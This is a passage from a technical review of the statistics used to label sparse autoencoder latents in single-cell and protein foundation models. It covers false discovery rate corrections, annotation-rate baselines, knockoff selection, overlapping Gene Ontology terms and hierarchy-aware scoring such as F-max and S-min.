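| 5 | 0.038 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No | No |

Rank 4 is the largest rank whose p-value is within its threshold, so the first four tests are significant. This includes rank 3, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. Six tests would be significant without a correction, and two with the Bonferroni correction.

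The thresholds come from estimating the share of findings that are false. A test with no real effect gives a p-value below $t$ with probability at most $t$, so $m$ tests give at most $mt$ false findings on average. If $k$ p-values fall below $t$, the share of false findings is at most about $mt/k$. Setting this bound equal to $\alpha$ gives $t=k\alpha/m$. The estimate treats all $m$ tests as if none had a real effect, so BH is stricter than necessary when many tests have real effects, a criticism Bora and colleagues mention. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, and terms that share genes are not independent.

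The cutoff for one test depends on the results of the others. In the table, 0.019 is significant because three of the other p-values are smaller. If it were the smallest of the ten, its cutoff would be 0.005.

This matters a lot for a list of 20 genes. Suppose the library has 5,000 terms, including the one from the earlier example, which covers 180 of 8,000 background genes. An overlap of three genes with that term has a p-value of 0.0096, so it would be significant only if about 960 terms had p-values at least that low. If no other term is enriched, the p-value has to be below 0.00001, which takes an overlap of six genes. Very small terms need less overlap. If a term covers only two genes and both are in the list, the p-value is 0.000006. The correction can therefore remove a three-gene overlap with an ordinary term and keep a two-gene overlap with a tiny one, unless the researcher sets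 a minimum term size. Schuster's pipeline requires at least 20 genes per term, while Kendiukhov mentions no minimum.

### Missing corrections in gene-list studies

In the 2022 audit by Wijesooriya and colleagues, 43% of articles either didn't correct their p-values or didn't describe the correction adequately. Some of these articles probably used tools that correct by default, so the share with uncorrected results may be lower than 43%.

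Bora and colleagues drew 1,000 genes at random, tested them against the pathways in Reactome, and repeated this 100 times. Without a correction for the number of tests, an average of 10.4 pathways per list had a p-value below 0.01, although no random list has a real association with any pathway. With an FDR cutoff of 0.01, the average fell to 0.02, or about two pathways in all 100 simulations.

They also applied both cutoffs to their leukemia data and estimated that about 45% of the uncorrected results could be false. Some of that 45% may be real, because a correction also removes weak real findings.

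### Tools that count too few tests

Software can also apply BH to the wrong number of tests. Ziemann and colleagues found that some popular tools drop every gene set that shares no gene with the list before they correct the p-values. Checking a set and finding no overlap is still a test, so dropping these sets makes $m$ too small and the thresholds too lenient. The choice of which sets to test should be based on how many of their genes are in the background, which doesn't depend on the list.

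With 2,000 genes in the list, this fault hardly changed the results on seven RNA sequencing datasets. With fewer than 500 genes, the faulty and corrected results differed much more, especially for GO and Reactome, whose gene sets are small. To show why, the table gives the chance that a random list from a background of 15,000 genes shares at least one gene with a set of 18 genes, the median size of the GO sets in their library.

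| Genes in the list | Chance of sharing a gene with an 18-gene set |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% |
| 500 | 46% |
| 125 | 14% |
| 20 | 2.4% |

A faulty tool would count nearly all the tests for the longest list and about one in 42 for the shortest. For a list of 20 genes and a library of 5,000 such sets, it would count about 120 tests, so the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0004 instead of 0.00001. An overlap of two genes would pass, with a p-value of 0.00025. If the sets are independent, about 70% of random lists share two genes with at least one of the 5,000 sets, so most random lists would get a label, compared with fewer than 1% under the correct count.

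In their simulation, Ziemann and colleagues changed the expression of genes in 5% of 200 random gene sets and tested which sets each method recovered. Counting the tests correctly raised average precision by 11.7% but lowered recall by 16.6%. Some of the faulty tool's extra findings were therefore real, and a researcher who mainly wants leads might accept its lower precision to get them. But the tool is unsuitable for counting labels, because it produces them even where there is nothing to find.

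Someone who writes a pipeline for latents can easily make the same mistake. To save time, they might test only the terms that contain at least one of a latent's 20 genes, then correct for only that number of terms. Kendiukhov doesn't say whether terms that contain none of the genes count as tests in his atlas.

### How many tests a study of latents runs

Simon and Zou searched about 4.4 million latent-concept pairs per layer, each at five activation thresholds. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, compared 16,384 latents with 9,276 concepts, or 152 million pairs. Kendiukhov's Geneformer atlas has 82,525 active latents and uses five databases. He doesn't say how many gene sets they contain, but if the total were 5,000, there would be about 413 million pairs, and a p-value cutoff of 0.05 could produce up to about 20 million false positives.

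For a given latent, the relevant number of tests is usually the number of terms tested. At Schuster's uncorrected cutoff of 0.01, up to ten of every 1,000 terms tested would pass by chance. Her average of 95.5 terms per latent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many terms were tested. If 4,000 were tested, up to 40 of the 95.5 could be due to chance.

Claye and colleagues use stricter cutoffs, though these are also uncorrected. Their cutoff for strong labels, 0.00005, is what a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level would give for 1,000 terms, and their cutoff for weak labels, 0.005, is what it would give for only ten. If the library is not much larger than 1,000 terms, strong labels are therefore fairly well protected against false positives from multiple testing, but weak labels are not.

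The strong cutoff also requires many random gene sets, because GSEA computes its p-value as the share of random sets that score at least as high as the real one. With 1,000 random sets, a common choice, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. A p-value below 0.00005 then means only that no random set scored as high as the real one, which could easily happen if the true p-value were 0.0005. Distinguishing 0.00005 from zero takes at least 20,000 random sets.

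### What the scope of the correction changes

Researchers who apply BH to latents have to decide which tests to correct together. They could correct separately for each latent, for each pair of latent and database, or once for a whole layer. These choices can give quite different results, even though researchers could report "FDR below 0.05" with any of them.

If a latent has no real association with any term, every label it gets is false, so the FDR is the probability that it gets any label. Correcting once across all the terms for that latent at an FDR of 5% therefore keeps this probability to at most 5% when the tests are independent.

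If the researcher corrects separately for each of five databases, the latent has five chances of 5% each. The chance that it gets at least one label can reach

$$1-0.95^5=0.226$$

or about 23%. Kendiukhov's supplement splits TRRUST into two kinds of test, and six separate corrections would raise the figure to 26%.

A single correction for a whole layer limits the share of significant latent-term pairs that are false, not the share of latents that are falsely labeled. The first layer of Geneformer has 23,959 significant pairs, so an FDR of 5% allows about 1,200 false ones, or 0.26 per latent. If these were spread at random, about 23% of latents would have at least one. In practice they would probably be concentrated in fewer latents, because a gene list that happens to match one term often matches similar terms too.

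Kendiukhov uses BH at 0.05 but names no scope in the paper or the supplement. The difference matters for his annotation rates, which were 52.4% for Geneformer and 31.0% for scGPT. Let $r$ be the annotation rate and $b$ the chance that a latent with no association gets a label. If every latent with a real association gets a label, the share of labeled latents that have no association is

$$\frac{b\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-b)}$$

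| Chance of a false label ($b$) | Falsely labeled, Geneformer | Falsely labeled, scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (one correction per latent) | 5% | 12% |
| 23% (five corrections per latent) | 27% | 65% |

If the test misses some real associations, the true shares are lower. Most labels in both atlases would be sound with one correction per latent, but most of scGPT's labels could be false with five. An FDR of 5% across latent-term pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that only 5% of the labeled latents have false labels.

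The atlas has some evidence that the lower figures are closer to the truth for Geneformer. Kendiukhov compared the latents with the 50 main directions of variation in each layer, found by singular value decomposition. Of the 82,525 latents, 189 pointed in nearly the same direction as one of these, and only 27 of the 189 (14.3%) had a label, compared with 52.5% of the rest. He also tracked the first layer's latents through later layers. About 83 reappeared in four to ten layers, and about three of these (3.7%) had a label.

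If a latent with no association had a 23% chance of getting a label, about 19 of those 83 should have had one. The test therefore doesn't seem to label latents indiscriminately. But these groups are small and not random. For example, a persistent latent might be active mostly at genes with few annotations, which would give it fewer labels than a random list. Running the test on random lists of 20 genes would show more directly how often it labels latents with no association.

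A correction across a whole layer can also distort comparisons between layers, because the BH cutoff rises with the number of significant results. Geneformer's first layer has 23,959 significant pairs and its eighth has 15,470, so correcting each layer separately would make the first layer's p-value cutoff about 1.5 times the eighth's. Weak associations would pass more easily in the first layer because it has more strong ones. The decline in annotation rate from 58.6% in the first layer to 45.4% in the ninth is probably real, but this correction would make it look steeper than it is.

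### Annotation rates and their baselines

The annotation rate also depends on how many databases a study uses, how long its gene lists are and how strict its annotation rule is. None of these has to do with what the model has learned. A rate is easier to interpret next to the rate for a comparison put through the same procedure.

| Study | Annotation rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov, Geneformer | 52.4% | None for random lists |
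| Kendiukhov, scGPT | 31.0% | None for random lists |
| *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* | About 64% | About 34% for raw activations |
| Lu and colleagues | 13.7% | 1.1% for an untrained dictionary |

The highest annotation rate in the table doesn't necessarily come with the best evidence. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, the autoencoder's latents received a significant label nearly twice as often as the raw activations of AIDO.Cell's twelfth layer. This supports the claim that the autoencoder separates biological signals that the raw activations mix.

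The raw activations of a trained model also carry biological information, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often the test gives a label by chance. A third of the activations may really track a known function, or the test may give labels too easily, in which case part of the 64% would also be an artifact. Running the test on an autoencoder with random weights, applied to the same layer, could distinguish these two cases.

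Lu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind. RumiFold is a chat model that they fine-tuned to predict protein structure from its own internal state. When it answers a question about a protein, it reads a "memory", a set of numbers that it computed for each residue while predicting the structure. They trained an autoencoder on the memory from 104 million residues. The autoencoder lost little information, since replacing the memory with its reconstruction lowered the F1 score of the model's GO predictions for 300 proteins only from 0.781 to 0.774.

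They labeled the latents with Swiss-Prot annotations of 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts that apply to residues and 8,714 that apply to whole proteins. A latent got a label only if it predicted the concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Of the trained latents, 13.7% got a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. If a trained latent with no real association also has a 1.1% chance of getting a label, the formula above implies that about 7% of the labeled latents are falsely labeled.

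Simon and Zou's shuffled model removed what the protein model had learned, whereas this control, an untrained dictionary, keeps the model as it is and removes only what the autoencoder learned. The gap between 13.7% and 1.1% therefore shows that training the autoencoder produced directions that match known biology far more often than random directions do. It doesn't show how much of that biology came from RumiFold's own training, since RumiFold gets its input from ESM-C, a protein language model.

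To answer that question, Lu and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the ESM-C input and on RumiFold's memory before it was fine-tuned on GO. They counted how many concepts of each kind had a dedicated latent.

| Autoencoder trained on | Annotation rate | Domains and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C input | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| Memory before GO training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
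| Memory after GO training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |

The input has the highest annotation rate but the lowest coverage of every kind of concept. Most of its labeled latents detect protein families, and a dictionary can contain many latents for similar families without covering more kinds of biology. The coverage suggests that RumiFold's training added information about functional sites. Comparing only the annotation rates would lead to the conclusion that training had destroyed biological information.

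Lu and colleagues note that a missing Swiss-Prot annotation counts against a latent, so their scores are lower bounds. They did not test whether changing a latent changes the model's answers. Their strict rule is one reason 13.7% looks low beside Geneformer's 52.4%, so the difference doesn't show that Geneformer's latents are more biological.

### Naming a latent after its best match

Researchers who compare a latent with many concepts usually name it after the best match. That match's score is too high on average, because picking the highest score favors concepts whose scores happen to be overestimates. If 5,000 independent concepts are tested and none has a real association with the latent, the smallest p-value is about 0.0002 on average. A p-value that small, which would be strong evidence for a concept chosen in advance, is no evidence for one chosen because it was the best of 5,000.

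F1 scores have the same problem. Suppose a latent responds to a shape that ten kinds of protein domain share, and its true F1 score is 0.45 for each of them. If the measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, at least one of the ten will exceed 0.5 about 82% of the time, and the best will be about 0.53 on average. The latent then gets the name of the domain with the best score. On new proteins, the latent's F1 score for that domain will be 0.45 on average and exceed 0.5 only 16% of the time.

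Checking a chosen label on new data corrects for the bias from searching many labels, because the researcher no longer searches at that stage. Simon and Zou use their test half for this check, and Lu and colleagues use held-out proteins.

Held-out cells don't help in the same way with gene lists. If a researcher chooses a term using half of the cells and tests it on the other half, the latent's top 20 genes will probably be nearly the same in both halves, so their overlap with the term will also be nearly the same, even if it arose by chance. This test would show that the list is stable, but testing the label would require new genes.

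One could instead choose the term using ten of the 20 genes and test it on the other ten. This leaves only one test, which needs no correction for the number of terms. If the term covers 180 of 8,000 background genes, an overlap of two among the remaining ten genes has a p-value of 0.02. The main drawback is that the search uses a shorter list. Genes that rise and fall together could also end up in both halves, so the second half would be less independent of the first than the calculation assumes.

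The label also depends on how the best gene set is chosen. Bora and colleagues point out that sorting by p-value favors large, generic gene sets with moderate enrichment. They recommend removing the terms that miss the FDR cutoff and then sorting the rest by the size of the enrichment. Claye and colleagues instead pick the process with the highest enrichment score and then check its p-value. Small gene sets reach extreme scores by chance more easily than large ones, so the top-scoring process can fail the cutoff and leave the latent unlabeled, even if a larger process with a slightly lower score would have passed and given a good label.

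In Kendiukhov's atlas, a labeled latent has 7.8 significant terms on average, so naming it after one term leaves out the others. Among the 2,583 labeled latents in the twelfth layer, the top match, which supplies the name, came from GO for 1,456, Reactome for 785, KEGG for 278, and TRRUST or STRING for the remaining 64. A study that used only one of these databases would have given many of the same latents different names.

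### Selecting latents with knockoffs

BH needs a valid p-value for each test, which is hard to get when latents are correlated. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, suggests model-X knockoffs, which don't need p-values. The method selects latents that carry information about some outcome and aims to limit the FDR among those it selects.

The method creates an artificial copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the outcome. The researcher then fits one model that predicts the outcome from the originals and the copies together. For latent $j$, the statistic is

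$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of the original in the fitted model and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its copy. If the latent has nothing to add, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j\le-t$ therefore estimates how many useless latents have $W_j\ge t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

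$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR, and selects every latent with $W_j\ge t$.

Enkhbayar tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. He took the 512 latents with the highest average activation from a dictionary of 32,768. With a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a statistic at or below the negative of the threshold.

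He concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% claim goes too far, because a method that limits false findings gives little information about what it missed. A useful latent can still fail if another latent carries the same information, since the model may give the weight to that one instead.

The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the latents. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a normal distribution, but a latent's activation is never negative and is often exactly zero. A copy with negative values is easy to tell from its original, so the two aren't really interchangeable. The copies are also worse when any latents in the set are nearly redundant. His construction uses the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to limit how much each copy can differ from its original, and redundancy makes that value very small.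 The copies then closely resemble the originals, and the method can miss real associations.

The experiment is also narrow, covering one layer, one task and one random seed. The 77.4% accuracy he reports is on the training data. He had to reduce the number of latents because the method requires more observations than latents, but selecting them by average activation excludes rare ones, which are often the most specific.

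Knockoffs also don't label latents, but they could help if the outcome were a biological annotation. For example, each observation could be a gene and the outcome whether it carries the term "DNA replication". The method would then select the latents that help predict the term. This would account for correlations between latents, which BH with ordinary Fisher tests does not. But it would need a separate run for each term, so a study of 5,000 terms would again have to correct for 5,000 searches. Genes expressed together would still not be independent observations.

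## Nested and overlapping terms

GO terms are nested, and separate databases describe many of the same processes, so a single group of genes usually matches several terms. Kendiukhov's atlas of Geneformer has 336,067 significant latent-term pairs for 43,241 labeled latents, an average of 7.8 terms each, but because of this overlap the average doesn't mean that a typical labeled latent responds to eight different things.

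### How one signal spreads through a branch

A gene annotated with a term also belongs to every ancestor of that term, so a gene annotated with "double-strand break repair" also counts toward "DNA repair", "DNA metabolic process", and so on up to the root of the hierarchy. This rule applies when a term is a kind of, or a part of, the term above it. It doesn't apply when a term regulates the one above it, because a gene that regulates DNA repair need not take part in it.

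A gene annotated with a term also belongs to that term's parents, so the overlap between a gene list and a term can only grow or stay the same as one moves up the hierarchy. As a made-up example, take a list of 20 genes and a background of 8,000, and suppose that "DNA repair" has two children, "double-strand break repair" and "nucleotide-excision repair", which share ten genes. The list contains four genes for double-strand break repair, two of which also belong to nucleotide-excision repair, and one gene annotated only with "DNA repair".

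| Term | Genes | In the list | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair (parent) | 180 | 5 | 0.000064 |
| Double-strand break repair | 40 | 4 | 0.0000025 |
| Nucleotide-excision repair | 50 | 2 | 0.0068 |

All three terms pass a cutoff of 0.01, but the list has only one clear signal, the four genes for break repair. The parent is significant mostly because it inherits those genes, and excision repair is significant only because two of them work in both kinds of repair. If the parent had its own parent with 400 genes, and none of the added genes were in the list, that term would still pass, with a p-value of about 0.0025. If it had 1,000 genes instead, the p-value would be about 0.095, and it would not pass.

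Terms can also overlap without being nested. Simillion and colleagues found that 26.5% of pairs of gene sets in the WikiPathways database share at least one gene, as do 50.5% of those in the Pathway Interaction Database. Most of these overlaps are small, but two or three genes can be enough to make a term significant when the gene list is short.

### Four ways to remove the borrowed signal

In 2006, Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer published two methods that use the structure of GO. The simpler one, elim, works from the bottom up:

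1. Test the lowest terms with the ordinary Fisher test.
2. If a term passes the cutoff, for instance 0.01, remove all its genes from every ancestor.
3. Move up a level, test each term with the genes it has left, and repeat.

In the example, both children pass, so "DNA repair" loses their 80 genes. Of its remaining 100 genes, one is in the list, which gives a p-value of 0.22. If neither child had passed, the parent would have kept all its genes, so elim can still find a signal spread thinly over several children. The drawback is the sharp cutoff, because elim removes all of a child's genes from the parent if the child's p-value is 0.0099 but none if it is 0.0101.

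Their other method, weight, avoids this by letting a gene count as a fraction. If a child term is more significant than its parent, the child's genes count for less in the parent and in all the parent's ancestors. If the parent is more significant, the shared genes count for less in the child. The fraction can be the ratio of the logarithms of the two p-values, which is 0.75 for "DNA repair" and break repair. The 40 break-repair genes then count as 30 in "DNA repair", so its overlap falls from five genes to about four and its p-value rises from 0.000064 to 0.0007.

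The parent-child test, which Grossmann, Bauer, Robinson and Vingron published in 2007, works in the opposite direction. It checks whether a term is more enriched than expected given its parent's enrichment, so the parent's genes become the background. The formula is the same as for ORA, but it counts only the list genes that belong to the parent. For break repair, the p-value is the probability that at least four of five genes drawn from the parent's 180 are among the 40 in break repair, which is 0.0090. For excision repair it is 0.43. If a term has several parents, the background can be either the genes that belong to any of them or only the genes that belong to all of them.

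None of these three methods compares terms in unrelated parts of GO, or in different databases. SetRank, the method of Simillion and colleagues, compares any two gene sets that share more genes than chance predicts:

1. Compute a p-value for every gene set and drop those above a loose cutoff, between 0.01 and 0.05.
2. For each overlapping pair, remove the shared genes from both sets and compute both p-values again. If one set contains the other, recompute only the larger one.
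3. If one set now fails the cutoff and the other still passes, record that the second invalidates the first.
4. Discard every set that a valid set invalidates. If A invalidates B and B invalidates C, discard only B, because the evidence against C came from a set that is itself invalid.
5. If both sets fail without the shared genes, keep both and flag the pair.

Without the ten shared genes, break repair still has two genes in the list and a p-value of 0.0025, while excision repair has none. Without the break-repair genes, "DNA repair" has one gene in the list and a p-value of 0.30. Both other terms therefore appear enriched only because of the genes they share with break repair.

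| Term | Ordinary test | elim | Parent-child | SetRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | 0.000064 | 0.22 | 0.000064 | Discarded |
| Double-strand break repair | 0.0000025 | 0.0000025 | 0.0090 | Kept |
| Nucleotide-excision repair | 0.0068 | 0.0068 | 0.43 | Discarded |

The parent's result in the parent-child column assumes that the parent sits directly under a root that covers the whole background. At a cutoff of 0.01, elim reports the two children, the parent-child test reports the parent and one child, and SetRank reports one term. SetRank's result matches how the example was built, but the other results aren't errors. Elim tests whether a broad term is enriched beyond what its significant descendants explain, and the parent-child test checks whether a narrow term is enriched beyond what its parents explain. A biologist who wants the most specific description would choose differently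 from one who wants the most secure.

### Good rankings against strict error control

These methods help readers decide which terms to read first, but it is harder to say how many of the terms they report are false. Corrections such as BH assume that each hypothesis was fixed in advance. With elim, the 100 genes used to test "DNA repair" depend on which of its child terms were significant, so a different gene list could have led to a different test.

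The p-values from elim and weight still need correction for multiple testing, although the manual of topGO, the software that implements both methods, suggests treating them as already corrected or unaffected by multiple testing. The lowest terms in GO have no descendants, so elim leaves their p-values unchanged. If a random list is tested against 5,000 such terms at a cutoff of 0.01, up to 50 can be expected to pass by chance, and elim removes none of them.

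Goeman and Mansmann took the opposite approach in 2008 with the focus level method, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%:

1. Choose a set of terms of medium breadth, the focus level.
2. Test them with Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails.
3. When a term is significant, declare all its ancestors significant without testing them.
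4. Below each significant focus term, form all possible unions of its descendants' gene sets. Test a set only once every larger set in this collection that contains it is significant.

The result is a connected piece of the hierarchy with a firm guarantee on the error rate, but the method loses power. With 100 focus terms, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0005 for anything to be significant. A signal in a narrow term has to be visible in the broader focus term above it, where unrelated genes dilute it. The number of unions also grows quickly, with 1,023 for ten separate descendants.

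Step 3 is valid only for a self-contained null. If one gene in a set differs between two groups, that gene also belongs to every larger set that contains the first. But a set can be enriched when a larger set containing it is not, as the 1,000-gene ancestor in the example showed, so the focus level method can't use Fisher p-values. The method is therefore hard to apply to a latent's gene list, for which the self-contained null is false almost by definition.

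SetRank falls between these positions. Simillion and colleagues describe its discarding step as "a data-driven form of multiple-testing correction". They then group the surviving sets into clusters that share no genes with each other, and apply Holm's correction to the clusters. When they shuffled the genes in 42 disease datasets, 0.09% of gene sets were significant at the 1% level with SetRank, compared with 2.5% with ORA. However, shuffling also removes the correlations between genes, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of correlations between clusters that share no genes.

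However, SetRank reported the expected disease in only 10 of the 42 datasets. In those ten, it typically ranked the disease among the top four of 522 sets. Most of the misses occurred before SetRank compared sets for overlap. The median p-value of the expected set before that step was 0.0997, so the set failed the first cutoff of 0.05 in at least 21 of the 42 datasets.

### Which term a latent displays

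Studies of latents mostly leave nested terms in place, and differ in what they do with them afterwards.

| Study | Terms recorded per latent | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov | All significant terms from five databases | The top match |
| Schuster | All GO terms with p below 0.01 and 20 to 500 genes | A map colored by broad GO category |
| Claye and colleagues | One GO process | The process with the highest enrichment score |
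| Simon and Zou | All Swiss-Prot concepts with F1 above 0.5 | The matched concepts |

In the Geneformer atlas, each of the first five layers has between 8,500 and 10,150 matches with GO and between 9,200 and 11,000 with Reactome. Many of the GO and Reactome matches probably describe the same biology. For example, the latent with CDK1 and CDC20 among its top genes has matches in GO, KEGG, Reactome and STRING that all describe cell division. Kendiukhov's labeling procedure does not merge such matches.

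The number of terms per labeled latent also varies by layer, from about 9.2 in the third layer to 6.5 in the seventeenth. This difference may reflect how deep in the hierarchy the labels lie rather than richer meanings in early latents. A latent that matches a narrow term tends to match several of that term's ancestors too, while a broad term has few ancestors to match.

Schuster's size limits remove the broadest terms, and Simillion and colleagues likewise set a maximum size to exclude vague sets such as "metabolic process". Related terms remain within these limits. The five most frequent terms for multiDGD include both "immune response" and "adaptive immune response", which is a kind of immune response. The five for Geneformer include both "translation" and "cytoplasmic translation".

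It is odd that "immune response" is in that list, because with inherited annotations it covers well over 1,000 human genes and the limit is 500. The pipeline probably counts only genes annotated directly with each term. This would reduce the overlap between parent and child terms, but it would also shrink broad terms arbitrarily, because a gene would drop out of "immune response" as soon as a curator gave it a more precise annotation.

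scFeatureLens uses the levels of GO only at the end, when it colors each latent on the map by its most common first-level term (one just below the root). The map separates mainly into cellular processes and biological regulation, which are too broad to label a latent. Finer levels wouldn't necessarily help, because terms at the same depth in GO can differ greatly in breadth, and a term with two parents can have two depths.

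Pruning with elim at a fixed cutoff would reduce the number of pairs from 336,067, perhaps by a lot, but would not change the annotation rate. The lowest significant term in a branch has no significant descendants, so elim removes none of its genes, and every labeled latent keeps at least one label.

Nested terms also make an FDR less informative. Suppose one true signal makes 19 nested terms significant, and one unrelated term passes by chance. One false term out of 20 is consistent with a 5% FDR, but a biologist would count two findings, one of them wrong. The 19 terms also make this false positive more likely, because the BH cutoff rises with the number of significant results.

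A method that compares terms by removing shared genes needs enough genes left afterwards, and a 20-gene list may not leave enough. In the example, SetRank kept break repair with only two genes remaining, and would have dropped it with one.

### Many latents with one label

An experiment usually produces one or a few gene lists, but a dictionary produces thousands, so the same label can appear hundreds of times. The 2,548 matching latents in Simon and Zou's best layer covered at most 143 concepts, or about 18 latents per concept. In Schuster's analysis of multiDGD, the most frequent GO term was attached to more than 2,500 of the 4,374 labeled latents.

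Some of this redundancy comes from the size of the dictionary. Schuster chose 10,000 latents because she preferred redundancy to missed signals. In her simulations with TopK autoencoders, where she knew the true variables behind the data, the number of latents per true variable grew roughly exponentially with dictionary size. A researcher can therefore increase the number of labeled latents by training a larger autoencoder on the same model.

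Overlap between terms matters when a count of latents is used as a count of concepts. Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents "at least 82,525 biological concepts" in 1,152 dimensions. That number is the total count of latents in 18 dictionaries, one per layer, each with at most 4,608 latents. In the first layer, one latent is labeled "cell cycle (G2/M)" and another "mitosis / chromosome segregation", and CDK1 is among the top genes of both. Almost half of the 82,525 latents have no label. The number of distinct terms left after pruning would be a better estimate of how many known concepts the atlas covers.

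But latents with the same label aren't always duplicates. Simon and Zou grouped latents by the similarity of their directions and found three that respond to the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Each is strongly active on the others' top proteins, so they seem to recognize the same kinds of kinase, but they are active at different positions. One is active on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, where the chemical reaction takes place, and the other two on different spots near the loop. The label "kinase" is correct for all three but hides this difference. The group may deserve one label, with each latent's position recorded separately.

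### Latents that are narrower than their label

A gene list loses nothing by being narrower than a term. Twenty genes for break repair would be highly enriched for "DNA repair" as well, because ORA doesn't ask how much of the term the list covers. An F1 score does. If a latent is active only where an annotation applies, but covers just a share $s$ of the annotated cases, its precision is 1, its recall is $s$, and

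$$F_1=\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

A latent with perfect precision and recall $s$ has an F1 score below 0.5 when $s$ is less than one third. Suppose a latent detects one family of kinases perfectly, and this family makes up a fifth of all annotated kinase domains. Its F1 score for the kinase domain is 0.33, so it gets no label, even though it is active only on kinases. Counting recall by domain, as Simon and Zou do, helps a latent that marks a small part of every kinase, but not one that marks only some kinases.

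Two of the three latents labeled as the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors have the opposite problem, because they also respond to other beta barrels. Simon and Zou report high recall but lower precision for both. If their recall is close to 1, their F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611 correspond to precisions of about 0.66 and 0.44. More than half of the weaker latent's active residues would then lie outside the labeled structure, yet it still gets a label when the perfect detector of one kinase family does not.

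A hierarchy could help with both cases. If the annotations included a parent concept for all beta barrels, the two broad latents would probably score higher on it than on the narrower concept. If they included the family of kinases, the narrow latent would score 1.0. F1 on a flat list of concepts does not distinguish a label that is slightly too broad from one that is unrelated.

### Scores that use the hierarchy

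Researchers who predict protein function have dealt with this problem for longer. They compare a protein's predicted GO terms with its true terms, normally including all ancestor terms in both sets. *ProtSAE* uses two common scores for this, F-max and S-min.

A classifier gives each term a score between 0 and 1, and every term that scores at least $\tau$ counts as predicted. For each protein, precision is the share of predicted terms that are true, and recall is the share of true terms that are predicted. With $P(\tau)$ as the average precision over proteins that have at least one prediction, and $R(\tau)$ as the average recall over all proteins,

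$$F_{\max}=\max_{\tau}\frac{2\,P(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{P(\tau)+R(\tau)}$$

Suppose a protein's true terms, excluding the root, are "DNA repair" and "double-strand break repair". Predicting only "DNA repair" gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F score of 0.67. Predicting "DNA repair" and "nucleotide-excision repair" gives an F score of 0.5. A score that accepts only the exact narrow term would give both predictions zero.

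F-max gives every term equal importance, although some say much more than others. S-min therefore weights each term $c$ by its information content, which is large if few of the genes that carry the parent terms also carry $c$:

$$IC(c)=-\log_2 \Pr(c\mid \text{parents of }c)$$

In the example, "DNA repair" covers 180 of 8,000 genes and is worth 5.47 bits. Break repair, with 40 of those 180, adds 2.17 bits, and excision repair would add 1.85. The remaining uncertainty, $ru$, is the total information in the true terms that the prediction missed. The misinformation, $mi$, is the total in the predicted terms that are false. Both are averages over proteins, and

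$$S_{\min}=\min_{\tau}\sqrt{ru(\tau)^2+mi(\tau)^2}$$

A lower distance is better. Predicting nothing for this protein gives a distance of 7.64, predicting only "DNA repair" gives 2.17, and adding the wrong child term raises it to 2.85. Most of the improvement comes from finding the right branch.

*ProtSAE* also builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Part of its dictionary consists of latents that the researchers assign to GO terms before training. The training then has three goals. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations of ESM-2, the assigned latents have to predict which proteins carry their terms, and the directions of these latents have to respect the relations between terms. For the last goal, each term is a ball in activation space, with a center $\mathbf{w}$ and a radius $b$. If term $i$ is a kind of term $j$, the training penalizes

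$$\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+b_i-b_j-\gamma\bigr)$$

which is zero if the child's ball lies inside the parent's, up to a margin $\gamma$. Leaving out the penalties for relations between terms made both function prediction and reconstruction worse, which suggests that the hierarchy adds information beyond the annotations themselves.

The table shows function prediction results averaged over the three aspects of GO. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained directly on ESM-2's activations.

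| Method | F-max | S-min |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.444 | 22.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.537 | 20.9 |
| *ProtSAE* | 0.579 | 20.9 |

The guided autoencoder beats the linear probe on F-max but ties with it on S-min, so its advantage may lie mostly in terms that carry little information. The comparison with the TopK autoencoder is less surprising, since that one was trained without annotations. A latent with an assigned term also provides different evidence from one that a researcher labels afterwards. It shows that the model's activations contain enough information to recover the term, but not that the model has a separate direction for it.

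Both scores in the table evaluate predictions made from many latents together. *ProtSAE* still uses the ordinary F1 score to match single latents to terms, testing 15 GO terms with 5,000 related and 5,000 unrelated proteins each. Because half of the proteins are positive, a latent that is always active would score 0.67. For the term "storage vacuole", the matching latents include those assigned to "lytic vacuole" and "fungal-type vacuole". These matches are at worst close to correct, but F1 gives no partial credit.

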